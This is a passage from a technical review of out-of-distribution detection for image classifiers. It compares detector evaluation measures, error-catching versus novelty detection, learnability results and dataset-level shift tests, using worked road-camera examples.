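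| Generalized ODIN | Accept | Reject | Reject | The classifier is always right on ordinary inputs and always wrong on changed ones |
| Averly and Chao | Accept if classified correctly | Accept if classified correctly | Reject | Always |

No real classifier fits any of the first three rows. Averly and Chao showed this with two networks for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. One was a standard ResNet-50, and the other was a version of CLIP with a similar architecture, trained on a much more varied set of images and captions. They used the maximum softmax probability as the detector, set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images, and tested it on four sets of changed images. The table shows the percentage of each set that the classifier got right and the percentage that the detector accepted.

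| Changed images | ResNet-50: right | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: right | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| Artistic renditions | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | 0.0 | 81.5 | 22.8 | 89.5 |

Accepting every image of a known class under new conditions would be dangerous, since ResNet-50 misclassifies about three in four sketches. But CLIP classifies six in ten renditions correctly, and rejecting them all would discard those correct answers. The detector isn't a good compromise either, because it accepts 65.7% of the sketches when ResNet-50 classifies only 24.1% correctly. At least 41.6% of all the sketches are therefore errors that the detector accepts.

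The table also shows how detection conflicts with generalization. On the three sets with a marked change of appearance, CLIP is more accurate than ResNet-50, and the detector also accepts more of the images. The trend continued with a larger CLIP model, which classified 87.7% of renditions correctly, while the detector accepted 96.1%. This fits the argument by Arora and colleagues that an ideal classifier's confidence contains no information about the background. The confidence of a classifier that handles snow well is therefore of little use for detecting snow.

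Averly and Chao then compared five detection scores on several networks, this time judging them by z. The maximum softmax probability was best at separating right answers from wrong ones. It let through the fewest mistakes on ordinary images with every network, and generally on changed images too. They think this makes sense because training a classifier to avoid mistakes optimizes that output. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that three other studies judging detectors by the classifier's mistakes also found no newer method that beat it. In Averly and Chao's comparison, no score was best overall at detecting new classes. The maximum softmax probability fell behind on the most accurate networks but did best with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

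They graded the detectors on changed images using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose the road camera takes 100 pictures in the snow and its classifier labels 60 of them correctly. The detector accepts 54 of those 60 and 10 of the 40 mislabeled pictures. Its precision, the share of accepted pictures that are correctly labeled, is 54/64, or 84%. Its recall, the share of correctly labeled pictures that it accepts, is 54/60, or 90%. The F1 score is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 87%.

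F1 scores were usually higher for networks that classified changed images more accurately. Averly and Chao see this as a way to resolve the dilemma, since improving generalization would also make mistakes easier to detect. But part of the relationship exists because a more accurate classifier raises the F1 score even if the detector hasn't improved. If the classifier is right about 60 of 100 pictures, a detector that accepts all of them has a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 75%. If the classifier were right about only 30, the same detector would score 46%.

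The label z counts lucky guesses as right answers. Suppose snow covers the lens completely and the classifier answers "car" to every white picture. On a street where 70% of the traffic is cars, z would be +1 for 70% of the pictures, although none of them shows anything. No detector could pick out the other 30%, because all the pictures look the same. Most engineers would want an alarm for every one. The labels also change whenever someone retrains the classifier, so a benchmark can't supply permanent ones.

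### What Outlier-Aware Accuracy rewards

Wang and colleagues also hope for robust classifiers that perform well under changed conditions, but they argue that someone still needs to know when conditions have changed, because accuracy usually falls. Their example is a vehicle trained to recognize cars by day and then used at night.

Their measure, Outlier-Aware Accuracy, is the share of test inputs on which the detector makes the correct decision at a given threshold. A decision is correct if the detector accepts an input that the classifier gets right or rejects an OOD input that the classifier gets wrong. In the snow example, the detector correctly accepts 54 pictures and correctly rejects 30, so its Outlier-Aware Accuracy is 84%. Accepting every picture would give 60%, and rejecting every picture would give 40%. For changed inputs, Outlier-Aware Accuracy is how often the detector predicts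 z correctly.

Outlier-Aware Accuracy can rank detectors differently from AUROC. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the maximum logit separated artistic renditions from ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 86.7%, against 80.5% for the maximum softmax probability. But when Wang and colleagues averaged Outlier-Aware Accuracy over all thresholds, the softmax baseline was slightly ahead, at 0.661 against 0.658. It also led under the two other training methods they tried. The differences are tiny, but they are consistent with Averly and Chao's finding that the detector that is best at finding changed inputs isn't necessarily best at finding the classifier's mistakes.

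Outlier-Aware Accuracy has two drawbacks as a guide for real systems. It treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, although the first could cause a crash and the second might only delay an operator by a few seconds. Its average over thresholds also includes settings nobody would use, such as rejecting nearly everything.

### When rejecting every changed input makes sense

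In their survey, Yang and colleagues accept the detection of covariate shift for some tasks. They suggest that OOD detection should find inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For most image classifiers this means new classes. They give three kinds of exception:

- Some models aren't meant to transfer to other settings. A game-playing program trained in one environment, for example, should refuse to act in a different one.
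- In high-risk work such as classifying medical images, a model may need to be very conservative and answer only for inputs that match its training data.
- Some privacy-sensitive applications call for the same restriction.

The medical case is less clear than it sounds. Three of the survey's four authors also wrote the full-spectrum paper, and one of that paper's benchmarks uses chest X-rays. Its classifier learns to recognize COVID-19 from 4,944 X-rays in a Spanish image bank, and the detector should then accept X-rays from two other sources, including a medical school in Hannover. Hospitals replace their machines, and a system that rejected every image from a new one would be of little use. But a benchmark like this can't show that accepting the images is safe, because the 375 X-rays from the other sources all show infected patients, and a classifier that answered "infected" to every unfamiliar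 X-ray would get them all right.

A hospital's decision probably depends on whether anyone has checked the classifier on the new machine. If nobody has, its error rate there is unknown, and the harm from a missed diagnosis can justify sending every image from that machine to a doctor. Once a check shows that the classifier works well on those images, sending them all to a doctor only adds unnecessary work.

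That can be a lot of work. Suppose the road camera takes 10,000 pictures on a snowy day and its classifier still labels 95% of them correctly. A detector that rejects every changed picture sends all 10,000 to an operator to prevent 500 mistakes. If the classifier labeled only 30% correctly, the same rule would prevent 7,000 mistakes and be much easier to defend.

### Whether a detector can find changed conditions without labels

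Even if an engineer wants a detector to identify changed conditions, small changes are difficult to detect without labelled examples. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) tests a generative model called CovariateFlow on corrupted photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. When the score was each image's likelihood, the mean AUROC was only 25.8%, so the model usually rated a corrupted photograph as more normal than a clean one. A different score from the same model had an average AUROC of 84% for changes in contrast and 78% for fog. For changes in brightness, it averaged only 58% and did worse as the change became more severe.

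*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) compares about twenty methods on changed versions of ImageNet. These include far shifts, such as corruptions and artistic renditions, and near shifts, such as ImageNet-V2 and images that a generative model made to resemble the originals. Unsupervised detectors failed on the near shifts, and those that rely on the classifier's class scores did worst, perhaps because these scores discard subtle differences. Supervised methods, which train on labelled examples of both ordinary and changed images, averaged an AUROC of 89.8% on near shifts, but most unsupervised methods beat them on far shifts.

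There is also a mathematical limit. If half the images are ordinary and half are changed, the lowest possible error rate for judging single images is

½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With a TV of 0.2, even a perfect method would misjudge 40% of the images.

Gabetni and colleagues propose a compromise between labelled and unlabelled data. Their method, S-PUNA, needs a set of ordinary images and an unlabelled pool that mixes ordinary and changed ones, such as the pictures a deployed camera collects. It works in five steps:

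1. It computes features for every image from a middle layer of a pretrained network.
2. It provisionally labels the pool images closest to the ordinary set as ordinary and those farthest away as changed.
3. It repeatedly adds more pool images to each group, according to which group their nearest neighbours belong to.
4. It stops when the variation among the changed images becomes concentrated in fewer directions, a sign that ordinary images have begun to slip in.
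5. It trains a small classifier on the two groups.

S-PUNA reached an AUROC of 97.9% on the near shifts and 98.5% on the far ones with a pool in which half the images were changed. When only 5% were changed, the average fell from 98.2% to 91.6%. The method also needs a pool that already contains the change, so it could learn to recognize snow from a week of winter pictures but couldn't flag the first snowy picture of the year.

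Gabetni and colleagues agree that covariate shift should not affect which class a classifier chooses, but they want to detect the shift for other purposes, such as spotting AI-generated images or warning that a sensor is drifting. Their results suggest that a network's middle layers keep information about conditions that should not affect its final answer. Detection and generalization therefore conflict mainly when the same score is used for both. With a separate detector, the road camera could classify the snow-covered car as a car and also alert its operator that the pictures have changed.

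## Do detectors of unfamiliar inputs catch the model's mistakes?

An operator who learns that the road camera's pictures have changed still doesn't know which labels are wrong. An input can be unfamiliar, the model can be unsure of its answer, and the answer can be wrong, but these often don't occur together. The software was confident about the horse even though it was unfamiliar, and unsure about the half-hidden bicycle even though it was familiar.

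Neither the input's unfamiliarity nor the model's uncertainty settles whether the label is right. The road camera's software may correctly label a snow-covered car unlike any in its training data, and it may be uncertain about the bicycle but still label it correctly. It may also label an ordinary daytime cyclist "pedestrian" with a probability of 97%, a mistake that neither unfamiliarity nor uncertainty would reveal. Researchers usually grade OOD detectors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs, although people usually install them to stop wrong answers.

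### What a perfect detector would miss

Suppose the software classifies 1,000 pictures. Of these, 900 show known classes under the usual conditions, and it gets 45 of them wrong. Another 60 show known classes under new conditions, and it gets 18 wrong. The last 40 show new classes, and it gets all of them wrong because it has no correct label to give. That makes 103 mistakes.

| Detector | Pictures rejected | Mistakes caught | Correct answers discarded | Error rate among accepted pictures |
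|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.3% |
| Perfect new-class detector | 40 | 40 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Perfect OOD detector | 100 | 58 | 42 | 5.0% |
| Perfect mistake detector | 103 | 103 | 0 | 0% |

The perfect OOD detector misses 45 of the 103 mistakes because it accepts every familiar picture, including those the classifier gets wrong. The error rate among the pictures it accepts is 5%, the same as the classifier's error rate on familiar pictures. Further progress in OOD detection can't lower that rate.

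A worse OOD detector can catch more mistakes. Suppose a second detector also rejects 100 pictures, made up of 50 familiar ones (30 mistakes), 20 taken under new conditions (12 mistakes) and 30 of new classes (all mistakes). It finds half of the OOD pictures and raises 50 false alarms, so it would do badly on an OOD benchmark. But it catches 72 mistakes and discards 28 correct answers, so it catches more mistakes and discards fewer correct answers than the perfect OOD detector.

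### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should grade detectors by the mistakes they catch. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right,

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. Out-of-model-scope detection means rejecting everything outside D_f. Averly and Chao later built their model-specific labels on the same principle. The detectors themselves can stay the same, since the proposal only changes how researchers grade them.

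On this view, OOD detection is a substitute for the real task, and it assumes that a network has learned whatever its training data contain. Guérin and colleagues object that it is also harder to define than the real task. When they made CIFAR-10 images steadily brighter, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2% and 37.9%. The images did not clearly become OOD at any particular step, but anyone with the correct labels can count the classifier's mistakes at every step.

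Their experiments used three image datasets, each paired with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained known classes with changed brightness, blur or pixelization, and three contained adversarial examples. With two networks, that made 54 tests. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels for which images were OOD. On the tests with new classes, its median recall for the classifier's mistakes was below 93%. It missed more of them under changed conditions and adversarial attacks.

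Even that result probably overstates how well OOD detection catches mistakes in practice, because recall rises with the number of new-class images in the test, and new classes are rare in most deployed systems. If a classifier gets 93% of 10,000 ordinary images right and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 mistakes, or 93%. With only 500 images of new classes, it catches 500 of 1,200, or 42%.

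Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether they were judged on catching the model's mistakes or on detecting OOD inputs. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It had the highest recall for mistakes but didn't stand out at detecting OOD inputs.

When the goal is to catch the model's mistakes, it may also help to train the detector without the images the model misclassifies. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images tend to lie far from the rest of their class, which stretches the detector's boxes. Leaving them out raised the mean recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box slightly, from 75% to 77%, while its mean precision stayed at 68%.

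For the other five detectors, they used the threshold with the best F1 score, which an operator can't find without labelled examples of what will go wrong. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) study how to set the threshold when nobody knows what kind of change is coming. In 116 of their 864 experiments, maximizing F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image. This can happen when mistakes dominate the examples used for tuning, because rejecting everything then earns a high F1 score.

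### Selective classification

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, and it developed from Chow's reject option. The system answers only if its confidence score g(x) reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the count above, the software alone has a coverage of 100% and a risk of 10.3%, and the perfect OOD detector lowers these to 90% and 5%.

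Researchers in this field mostly tested on inputs from the training distribution, so they overlooked unfamiliar inputs, while OOD researchers overlooked errors on familiar ones. Several papers now combine the two tasks. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) covers both ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, and lets the user set their relative importance. A hospital might decide, for example, that diagnosing an unknown disease as a known one is ten times as bad as confusing two known ones. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also defines a single classifier meant to do both.

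*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) contrasts OOD detection, which separates OOD inputs from all familiar ones, with the combined task of detecting both OOD inputs and mistakes, which separates correctly classified familiar inputs from everything else. It defines OOD inputs as those from new classes. In the count, a perfect system for the combined task would reject the 40 new-class pictures and the 45 familiar mistakes. The setup doesn't cover the 60 pictures of known classes in new conditions, although they account for 18 mistakes.

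A score designed for OOD detection may help little with the combined task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested text classifiers on four mixtures of familiar and OOD texts. The energy score, a smoothed version of the maximum logit, barely reduced the risk on any of them.

Engineers often combine the two kinds of doubt with a simple rule, which rejects an input if it looks too unfamiliar and otherwise classifies it as usual. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, criticize this because the classifier's confidence has no say in the rejection, so the system may discard unusual pictures that are easy to classify. Their alternative turns unfamiliarity into a raw score for an extra class, "none of these":

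1. Take a fresh set of ordinary inputs and measure how unfamiliar each one is.
2. Relabel the most unfamiliar 5% as "none of these".
3. Learn a function that converts unfamiliarity into a raw score, so that the extended classifier predicts these labels well.
4. Apply the softmax to the ordinary scores and the new one together.

If the horse picture's unfamiliarity converts to a raw score of 6 and its class scores are 1, 2 and 5, it gets a 72% probability of "none of these". A picture with the same unfamiliarity but class scores of 11, 12 and 15 gets about 0.01%, because the evidence for a known class outweighs its unfamiliarity. The method beat the simple rule on a range of ImageNet tests and needs no OOD examples, but it assumes that the strangest ordinary inputs are a reasonable guide to real outliers.

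### How the standard softmax score does when mistakes count

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from four fields that all aim to catch a classifier's failures but test their methods differently. They criticize the standard test for OOD detection, much as Guérin and colleagues do, for rewarding a detector when it accepts familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

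They also criticize research that evaluates detectors only by how well they detect the classifier's mistakes. Some methods alter the classifier and so change which answers it gets wrong. Such a method could raise its AUROC for detecting mistakes by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes were easy to spot.

Their preferred measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve, the average risk over all thresholds. Suppose a classifier answers four questions and, in order of falling confidence, gets them right, right, wrong and right. As coverage grows from one answer to four, the risk is 0, 0, 33% and 25%, which averages about 15%. If the wrong answer had the lowest confidence, the average would be about 6%. The area shrinks when the classifier makes fewer mistakes or ranks its mistakes lower in confidence.

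The table shows some of Jaeger and colleagues' results for two kinds of image classifier, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained on CIFAR-100. The results are percentages, and lower is better. For the new-class tests, they left out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images.

| Test images | Convolutional network: maximum softmax | Convolutional network: maximum logit | Vision transformer: maximum softmax | Vision transformer: Mahalanobis distance |
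|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of a known class | 23.0 | 23.3 | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 28.9 | 31.2 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 32.1 | 27.0 | 25.5 | 22.2 |

The two scores associated with detecting new classes have an advantage only in the bottom rows. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat the softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures. An engineer who expects mostly new classes might still choose a method other than these baselines.

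They also found that the usual 32-bit arithmetic makes the baseline perform worse. When a classifier is very confident, the computer rounds its top probability to exactly 1, so many images tie and can't be ranked against each other. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting mistakes was 86% with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit ones. This rounding may partly explain some published improvements over the baseline.

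### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept the aim of finding inputs from a different distribution, but argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool. Detectors that use the classifier's features measure whether those features are unusual, and detectors that use its class scores measure whether the predicted label is uncertain, but neither measurement establishes where the input came from.

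Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which classifies 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs, whose features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. The network hadn't learned any feature that separates cats from dogs, because it didn't need one to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

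To see how far this matters for large networks, Li and colleagues ran an oracle test on four networks trained on ImageNet:

1. They extracted the features of ImageNet images and of images from an OOD dataset.
2. They trained a simple linear classifier, the oracle, to tell the two sets of features apart. A real detector couldn't do this, because it has no OOD examples.
3. They measured the oracle's AUROC on images held back from its training, and treated the shortfall from 1 as error that no detector using those features could remove.
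4. They also found the directions in feature space that best separated the two sets and recomputed the Mahalanobis distance in those directions alone.

The oracle couldn't fully separate the harder OOD sets, so the features lacked some of the information needed. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the best directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, so irrelevant features had obscured much of the information that was present. The best directions depended on the outliers. For one transformer, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

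Calling the oracle's shortfall irreducible is a slight overstatement, because the oracle draws a flat boundary and a curved one might separate features that a flat one can't. The larger finding doesn't depend on this, since the practical detectors performed much worse than even the flat-boundary oracle.

Class scores fail as OOD detectors in two ways. First, they can be low for in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network reasonably gives no single label a high score. The AUROC for distinguishing images of new classes from these photographs fell to about 0.6. Second, class scores can be high for OOD images, such as the striped textures. Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images.

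Li and colleagues then examine the usual remedies. Disagreement among several models shrinks as the training data grow, because the models converge on the same answers, even though dogs are still new to models trained on cats and trucks. Adding an "unseen" class works only for outliers like those in training. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters, which are more like porcupines. Outlier exposure helped with most new classes but reduced accuracy on known classes under changed conditions by more than 10%. Even a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data left more than 5% of the error they call irreducible on ImageNet-OOD.

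### Why density models rate outliers as likely

Generative models sometimes give outliers a higher density than ordinary data, even though they seem a more direct tool because they can estimate the density p(x). Aldomà and colleagues review several explanations. One is that the density falls as an image becomes more complex, so a plain picture can score as very likely whatever it shows. Another is that the density mixes low-level statistics, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, with the content that people care about.

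Li and colleagues argue that a perfect density wouldn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and p(x) supplies only the denominator. In their example, the ordinary data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the outliers one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 describes the ordinary data perfectly, but it treats −2 as being just as strange as 2. Its AUROC works out at about 0.86. A hopeless model centred far to the left rates every input as stranger the further right it lies, and reaches 0.92. That only works because the outliers are on the right. If they were centred on −2, the same model would score 0.08.

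The density also depends on distinctions that may not matter. Suppose half the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of ten breeds, with the breeds of each animal equally common. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so it rates every dog as stranger than every cat. Someone trying to detect animals other than dogs and cats would want the model to ignore breed.

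Some researchers therefore measure whether an input is typical rather than whether its density is high. In a standard normal distribution with 10,000 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 100 units away. A point at the centre is extremely atypical when judged by distance, but typical when judged by the average of its coordinates, which is close to 0 for most samples. Li and colleagues conclude that someone still has to choose which property to judge by.

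Experiments with images suggest the same thing. Li and colleagues fitted a density to a network's features, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse. A modern image generator, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, failed badly at detecting textures as unfamiliar because it could often reconstruct them accurately without having trained on them.

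Aldomà and colleagues want to use the input density, p(x), alongside the class probabilities. To test how much this could help, they multiplied the classifier's confidence by the true density, which is unavailable in deployment. This substantially improved the risk-coverage curve when a fifth of the images were OOD.

### How much of the objection survives

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that the question they call wrong is often the right one for catching mistakes. A network that is unsure about a photograph of several objects may well choose the wrong label, so flagging the photograph is useful, even though an OOD benchmark counts the flag as a false alarm. Jaeger and colleagues' results support this, since the plain softmax score did best at detecting most kinds of failure.

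The reply doesn't cover inputs from new classes that the classifier labels confidently. If the three-class network accepts a dog, it has made a mistake, however one grades it. So the objection is strongest where new classes resemble known ones, and weakest where a classifier fails on familiar or slightly altered inputs.

Pretraining on varied data also helps, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that has learned to distinguish more things has more features for recognizing a new one. But some of the improvement on ImageNet-OOD is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset's images come from ImageNet-21K, and the best networks in one comparison had trained on that collection.

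Faulty tests can make detectors look worse than they are. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) obtained an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, with memos as the OOD class. But the network had been trained on memos, and the data that defined "normal" for the detector also included them, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A check of 24 standard dataset pairs found no sign that this error is common among them, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the results of Li and colleagues.

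The corrected tests support the main point. In 19 clean settings, a classifier trained on labelled outliers separated them with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. Balachandran describes the signal as "decodable but not detectable", meaning that the information is present but finding it requires knowing what to look for.

### What learning theory can guarantee

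Theorists have studied whether enough training data would solve this problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, considers families of possible situations, where each situation has one in-distribution and one OOD distribution. It calls OOD detection learnable for a family if some algorithm that sees only in-distribution examples gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error in every situation in the family, given enough examples.

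Out-of-distribution detection isn't learnable in general if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can overlap. For example, a nearly white picture might show a car or a cow in a blizzard. Whether a detector trained only on cars should reject it depends on how often pictures of cows look like this, which the detector can't learn from any number of car pictures.

OOD detection can be unlearnable even when the known and OOD distributions don't overlap. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable across all such pairs of distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels has about 10 to the power of 7,398 possible versions, so the guarantee means little in practice. They also find conditions that allow learning, including cases where OOD images differ clearly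 from the known ones in both class and style. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability to see how much of this pessimism remains. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every situation in the family. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm choose when to stop collecting examples, so it can collect more in harder situations.

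Even then, separation alone does not guarantee that an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs. Suppose a sensor's normal readings seem to fill the range from 0 to 1. They may actually fill it, or they may take an enormous number of separate values, with every faulty reading falling in a gap between them. A finite sample can look the same in both cases. A detector that accepts readings in the gaps misses the faults in the second case, and one that rejects them discards most normal readings in the first. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share α of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every such situation. With 10% OOD inputs, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error from accepting everything. The same line of argument disproves the 2022 paper's conjecture that OOD detection is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists within a class of rules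 simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

They recover positive results by adding assumptions:

| Assumption, besides separate distributions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known width between normal data and outliers | Yes | If the normal data also lie within a region of known size |
| A density, for either the normal data or the outliers, that can't change faster than a known rate | Yes | If the normal data also lie within a region of known size |
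| Normal data fill a convex region, one without dents or holes | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| A convex region, and normal data that have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If the gap between normal data and outliers is known, the algorithm draws a ball around each training example with a radius equal to the gap and accepts only inputs inside a ball. No outlier can lie inside a ball, and with enough examples the balls cover nearly all the normal data.

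If the normal region is convex, a detector can use a similar trick and accept everything between the training examples, since those points must also belong to the region. Convexity alone is not enough, because almost all the normal data could lie on the rim of a circle. Joining any finite number of points on the rim gives a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so the detector would reject nearly every new normal input. Requiring the data to have a density rules this out, because a rim has no area.

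Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have properties like these. That is plausible but hard to check for photographs. The gap also has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats may be well separated as pictures, but they are in the same place in the three-class network's feature space. The analysis also ignores class labels, so a learner that meets its guarantee only approaches the perfect OOD detector, and even that detector accepts 45 wrong answers in the count of 1,000 pictures.

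## What changes when a whole dataset is judged instead of a single input?

The perfect OOD detector in the 1,000-picture example judges each picture separately. An operator can instead compare a whole week's pictures with the training data, a method researchers call dataset shift detection. This can reveal changes too small to notice in any single picture. However, it can raise an alarm only after enough pictures have arrived, and the alarm doesn't identify which ones are unfamiliar.

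### Two hypothesis tests

Both problems are hypothesis tests. Let P be the distribution of the training inputs. For a single input x, the hypotheses are

H₀: x came from P, against H₁: x came from some other distribution.

For a sample of n inputs from a distribution Q, they are

H₀: Q = P, against H₁: Q ≠ P.

Jaziri and colleagues define OOD detection as a judgment about a single input. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define "out-of-distribution" as a property of a whole dataset, so the same term can describe either one input or a large collection of them. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, point out that their problem, detecting dataset shift, reduces to anomaly detection when there is only one new input.

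That reduction loses a lot, because one input is weak evidence about a distribution. A picture of a bicycle could come from a street where one road user in ten is a cyclist or from one where four in ten are. A single-input test can therefore only look for inputs that P rarely produces, while a test on a sample can also detect a change in how often ordinary inputs occur.

### How a two-sample test works

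A two-sample test compares new data with a reference sample that the engineers set aside before deployment. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of the most common, works like this on detection scores:

1. Compute the score of every picture in both samples.
2. For each possible cut-off, find the share of each sample that scores at or below it.
3. Take the largest gap between the two shares.
4. Work out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. This probability is the p-value.
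5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is below the chosen false-alarm rate, often 5%.

The five known road users from the first AUROC example scored 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.40, and the five horses scored 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60. Four of the five road users scored 0.15 or lower, compared with one of the five horses. The gap between these shares is 0.6, and no other cut-off gives a larger one. There are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five, and 90 of them (36%) give a gap of at least 0.6. The p-value is therefore 36%, so the test does not detect a difference, despite the AUROC of 0.84. With 50 pictures in each sample and the same gap, the p-value would be below one in a million.

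A network usually outputs several numbers per picture. One option is to test each number separately and divide the false-alarm rate by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With ten class probabilities, at least one p-value must then be below 0.5% to signal a difference. Another option is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares pictures in pairs. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples, so it is close to zero when the distributions match. A third option is to train a domain classifier to tell reference pictures from new ones. If it gets at least 59 out of 100 unseen pictures right, it is unlikely to be guessing.

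Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how the features relate to each other. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 samples of two features whose individual distributions stayed the same while their correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on the two features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so neither detected the change. They then tested the Shapley values of a model that had learned to predict the product of the two features. Shapley values divide each prediction among the features, and because this model predicted their product, the change in correlation affected the values. The p-values fell below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

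### Small shifts and single outliers

Suppose the road camera's strangeness scores in ordinary conditions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. Light snow then raises every score by 0.2. The share of pictures above the threshold rises to 7.4%, the probability that a standard normal value exceeds 1.445. Out of 500 pictures, the detector flags about 37 instead of 25.

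The average of 500 scores varies much less than a single score. Its standard deviation is 1/√500, or 0.045, so a threshold of 0.074 gives a 5% false-alarm rate. Under snow the average centres on 0.2, which is 2.8 standard deviations above that threshold, and the test raises an alarm 99.8% of the time. For n pictures, the probability of an alarm is

Φ(0.2√n − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. This gives 16% for ten pictures, 64% for 100 and 88% for 200.

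A single outlier has the opposite effect. If the snow melts and one horse scores 6, the single-input detector flags it easily. But the horse raises the average of 500 scores by only 0.012, so the probability that the dataset test raises an alarm increases from 5% to only 8%.

The operator could test a batch by its highest score instead of its average, with a threshold of 3.71 to keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per batch. That test would always catch the horse but would usually miss the snow.

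| Test | Every score rises by 0.2 | One picture scores 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each picture separately | Flags 7.4% of pictures instead of 5% | Flags that picture |
| Average of 500 | Alarm 99.8% of the time | Alarm 8% of the time |
| Highest of 500 | Alarm about 10% of the time | Alarm every time |

### Detecting label shift

Label shift, a change in the class proportions alone, is hard to detect one picture at a time. When the new cycle path raised the share of bicycles from 10% to 40%, a detector that flags 5% of the pictures in every class would still have flagged 5% overall. If it flagged 8% of bicycles and 5% of everything else, the overall share flagged would have risen only from 5.3% to 6.2%.

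The operator can detect the change quickly by counting the predicted labels. Suppose the software labels every picture correctly and the operator raises an alarm if at least five of 20 pictures show bicycles. The operator would raise an alarm about 4% of the time with the old proportions and about 95% of the time with the new ones.

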